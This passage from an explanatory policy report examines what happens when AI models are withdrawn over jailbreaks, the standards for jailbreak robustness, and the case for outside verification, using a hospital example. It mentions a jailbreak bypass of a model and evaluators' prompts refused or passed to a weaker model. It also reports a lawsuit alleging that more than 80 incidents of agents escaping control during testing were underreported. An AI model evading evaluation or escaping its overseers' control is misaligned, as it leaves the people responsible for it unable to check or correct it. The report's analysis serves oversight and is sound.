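The hospital could switch to another model, but its safety evidence for Fable 5 wouldn't apply to the replacement. If clinicians had checked 30,000 of Fable 5's summaries to show that dangerous mistakes were rare, they would need to check another 30,000 from the replacement to make the same claim. The hospital therefore needs to test a backup before it loses access to Fable 5. It would also need to do some retesting before going back to Fable 5, because the model returned with a stricter classifier.

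Gartner advises organisations not to rely on a supplier's automatic replacements after a withdrawal, and to rank their uses by importance, by how independently the model acts and by whether staff can undo its mistakes. Organisations should pause any work that can't tolerate a change in quality or safety behaviour, and staff will have to take some of it back. At the hospital, drafting routine letters could move to another model the same day, but clinicians should write the summaries that affect prescribing until the hospital has tested the replacement.

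Mishcon de Reya notes that most contracts with AI providers let them suspend service to comply with regulations, so the hospital might have no claim for the cost of the extra work. The firm expects regulators in health care and critical infrastructure to ask about dependence on a single foreign supplier.

If a language model were withdrawn, a water utility that keeps such models away from its equipment would still supply water, but its security staff might lose a tool they rely on. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cybersecurity industry, whose companies use such models to find and fix flaws. Attackers who had downloaded an open-weight model could still use it during the suspension.

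An open-weight model is attractive as a backup because nobody can withdraw it once it has been downloaded. Its weaker safeguards against misuse matter less for a hospital that controls who uses it. But weak resistance to planted instructions would still be a problem, so the hospital would need to limit what the model could do.

Other technologies also create this kind of dependence. *Microsoft outage raises questions over UK's critical digital infrastructure* (Breese, 2026) describes a failure in November that crippled NHS trusts, courts and police forces. The fault was in software these organisations had used for years. A model can also become unavailable through a fault, or because a government or developer decides that its safeguards have failed.

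Hospitals shouldn't want to rule out a shutdown. If a jailbreak of a very capable model were helping criminals attack hospitals, switching the model off quickly could save lives, even though hospitals that used it properly would also lose access. Quick repair also reduces privacy. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customers' data from Fable 5 so that it can study jailbreaks, and a hospital has to decide whether that data can include patients' records.

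### Who sets the bar

Only one of the main standards that apply to frontier language models sets a public, measurable level of robustness, and it is voluntary for developers.

| Standard | Who judges | Public, measurable level of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | The developer | None |
| FAR.AI's Minimal Standard | FAR.AI | Yes, for common attacks fixed in advance |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Federal agencies, if the developer takes part | None, because the benchmarks are classified |
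| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, with outside assessment for some products | None |
| US medical-device law | The Food and Drug Administration | No general level |
| California law | The developer, then the courts | None |

**Company frameworks** leave the main decisions to the developer. According to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, firms decide when a model has crossed a threshold for cyber risk and which safeguards are sufficient, and they also weigh the benefits to defenders. A developer knows its own model best and can act within hours.

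FAR.AI's Minimal Standard can be measured by counting universal jailbreaks, using FAR.AI's 75% threshold. Timm and colleagues defined a minimum because that is much easier than defining a sufficient level, which would require detailed risk modelling and a full safety case.

The 75% threshold makes results comparable but is lenient. If every known jailbreak worked on 70% of harmful requests, the model would count as having no universal jailbreaks, although an attacker would get most of what they asked for.

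**The US executive order** came a week before Fable 5's release. It lets developers voluntarily give the government certain new models up to 30 days before other partners get them (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, 2026). The National Security Agency runs the classified benchmarks, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Another firm, Pillsbury (2026), notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing.

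Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department forced a model off the market anyway. An official told Axios that future models at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration first, and a person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime". Developers therefore need something close to a licence, but the government has not published the conditions for getting one.

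The EU AI Act counts emergency triage systems, AI in many medical devices, and AI safety components in water, gas and electricity supply as high-risk. Providers of these systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resistance to attempts to manipulate the system. The Act sets no numerical threshold for "appropriate" and leaves much of the detail to technical standards.

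These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for stand-alone systems and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. A hospital buying an AI triage system today can't assume that its supplier has to meet these duties. Separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models include adversarial testing, but they also set no pass mark.

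**US medical-device law** applies to products based on their intended use. A company that sells software to diagnose or treat patients generally has to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reasonable assurance that the software is safe and effective for that use. Makers of devices that can connect to the internet must also plan for security flaws. The FDA judges the evidence for each device, so it could require a measured error rate for one product without setting a maximum attack success rate for all products.

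The FDA may never review many hospital uses of language models. Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians, if the clinicians can independently review the reasons for its recommendations. The exemption depends on this human check, which weakens when staff are busy or come to trust the tool. A general chatbot that its developer doesn't market for diagnosis or treatment may also fall outside the agency's rules, even if patients use it for those purposes.

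California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them choose their own thresholds. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face, relying on older and broader laws. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a community shares. The state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27.

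OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Boone (2026) writes in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the company's spokesperson also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since the break-in. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The state is seeking $2,500 for each proven violation by each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two entities would owe $400,000 in total, which would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size. Counting each misled customer as a violation would produce a far larger total. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and wants a judge to order changes to its practices, which could matter more than the fines.

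The deception claim depends on whether OpenAI's practice matched its promises, so a developer could reduce its legal risk by promising less instead of protecting people better. The nuisance claim is more relevant because it concerns the danger itself, but courts usually act after something has gone wrong. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over alleged harm to children and adults, including dangerous medical advice. A judgment in those cases might make developers more careful, but it wouldn't set a level of robustness that a hospital could check before buying.

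### The case for and against outside verification

The strongest reason for outside verification is that developers have a financial interest in finding their own safeguards sufficient. Anthropic judged the Fable 5 jailbreak minor, and OpenAI judged its GPT-5.5 repair sufficient. Both may have been right, but each would have lost sales by concluding the opposite. Outsiders can also compare models. In *GPT 5.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that every laboratory should run all the tests that any of them runs, which would let buyers compare competing models' results on the same tests.

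An outside judge may have interests too. When the US government imposed the export controls, it had been in a dispute with Anthropic for months over military uses of Anthropic's models. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser quoted by Nolan, couldn't tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Sacks denies that the controls were connected to the dispute. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

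Testing is also expensive, and the safeguards can interfere with it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to a weaker model. Only the developer can grant the special access testers need to get round this. Anthropic has promised government testers early access, computing power and staff to work with them. A small developer might struggle to offer as much.

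Some secrecy is unavoidable, because publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. But a hospital can't use a classified score, and it can't judge a shutdown if the government doesn't explain the threat. Testers can keep their methods private and still publish results, as Gray Swan does with its tracker.

Slow reviews can also do harm. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by three to seven months, a 30-day review uses up between a seventh and a third of the time defenders have to prepare, unless they get access during the review. Developers also release new versions so often that customers may have stopped using a model by the time its review ends.

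Outside testing doesn't find everything. The US government and AISI helped test Fable 5 before its release, but Amazon still reported a bypass within three days. The testers may have missed it, or they may have been looking for more serious jailbreaks. More testing before release might not have changed the outcome.

Checking a repair takes much less work than testing a whole model, so the objections about cost and delay are weaker there. AISI would probably have needed only a few more days with a working configuration to retest GPT-5.5, and it could have published how many hours its experts needed without revealing their method.
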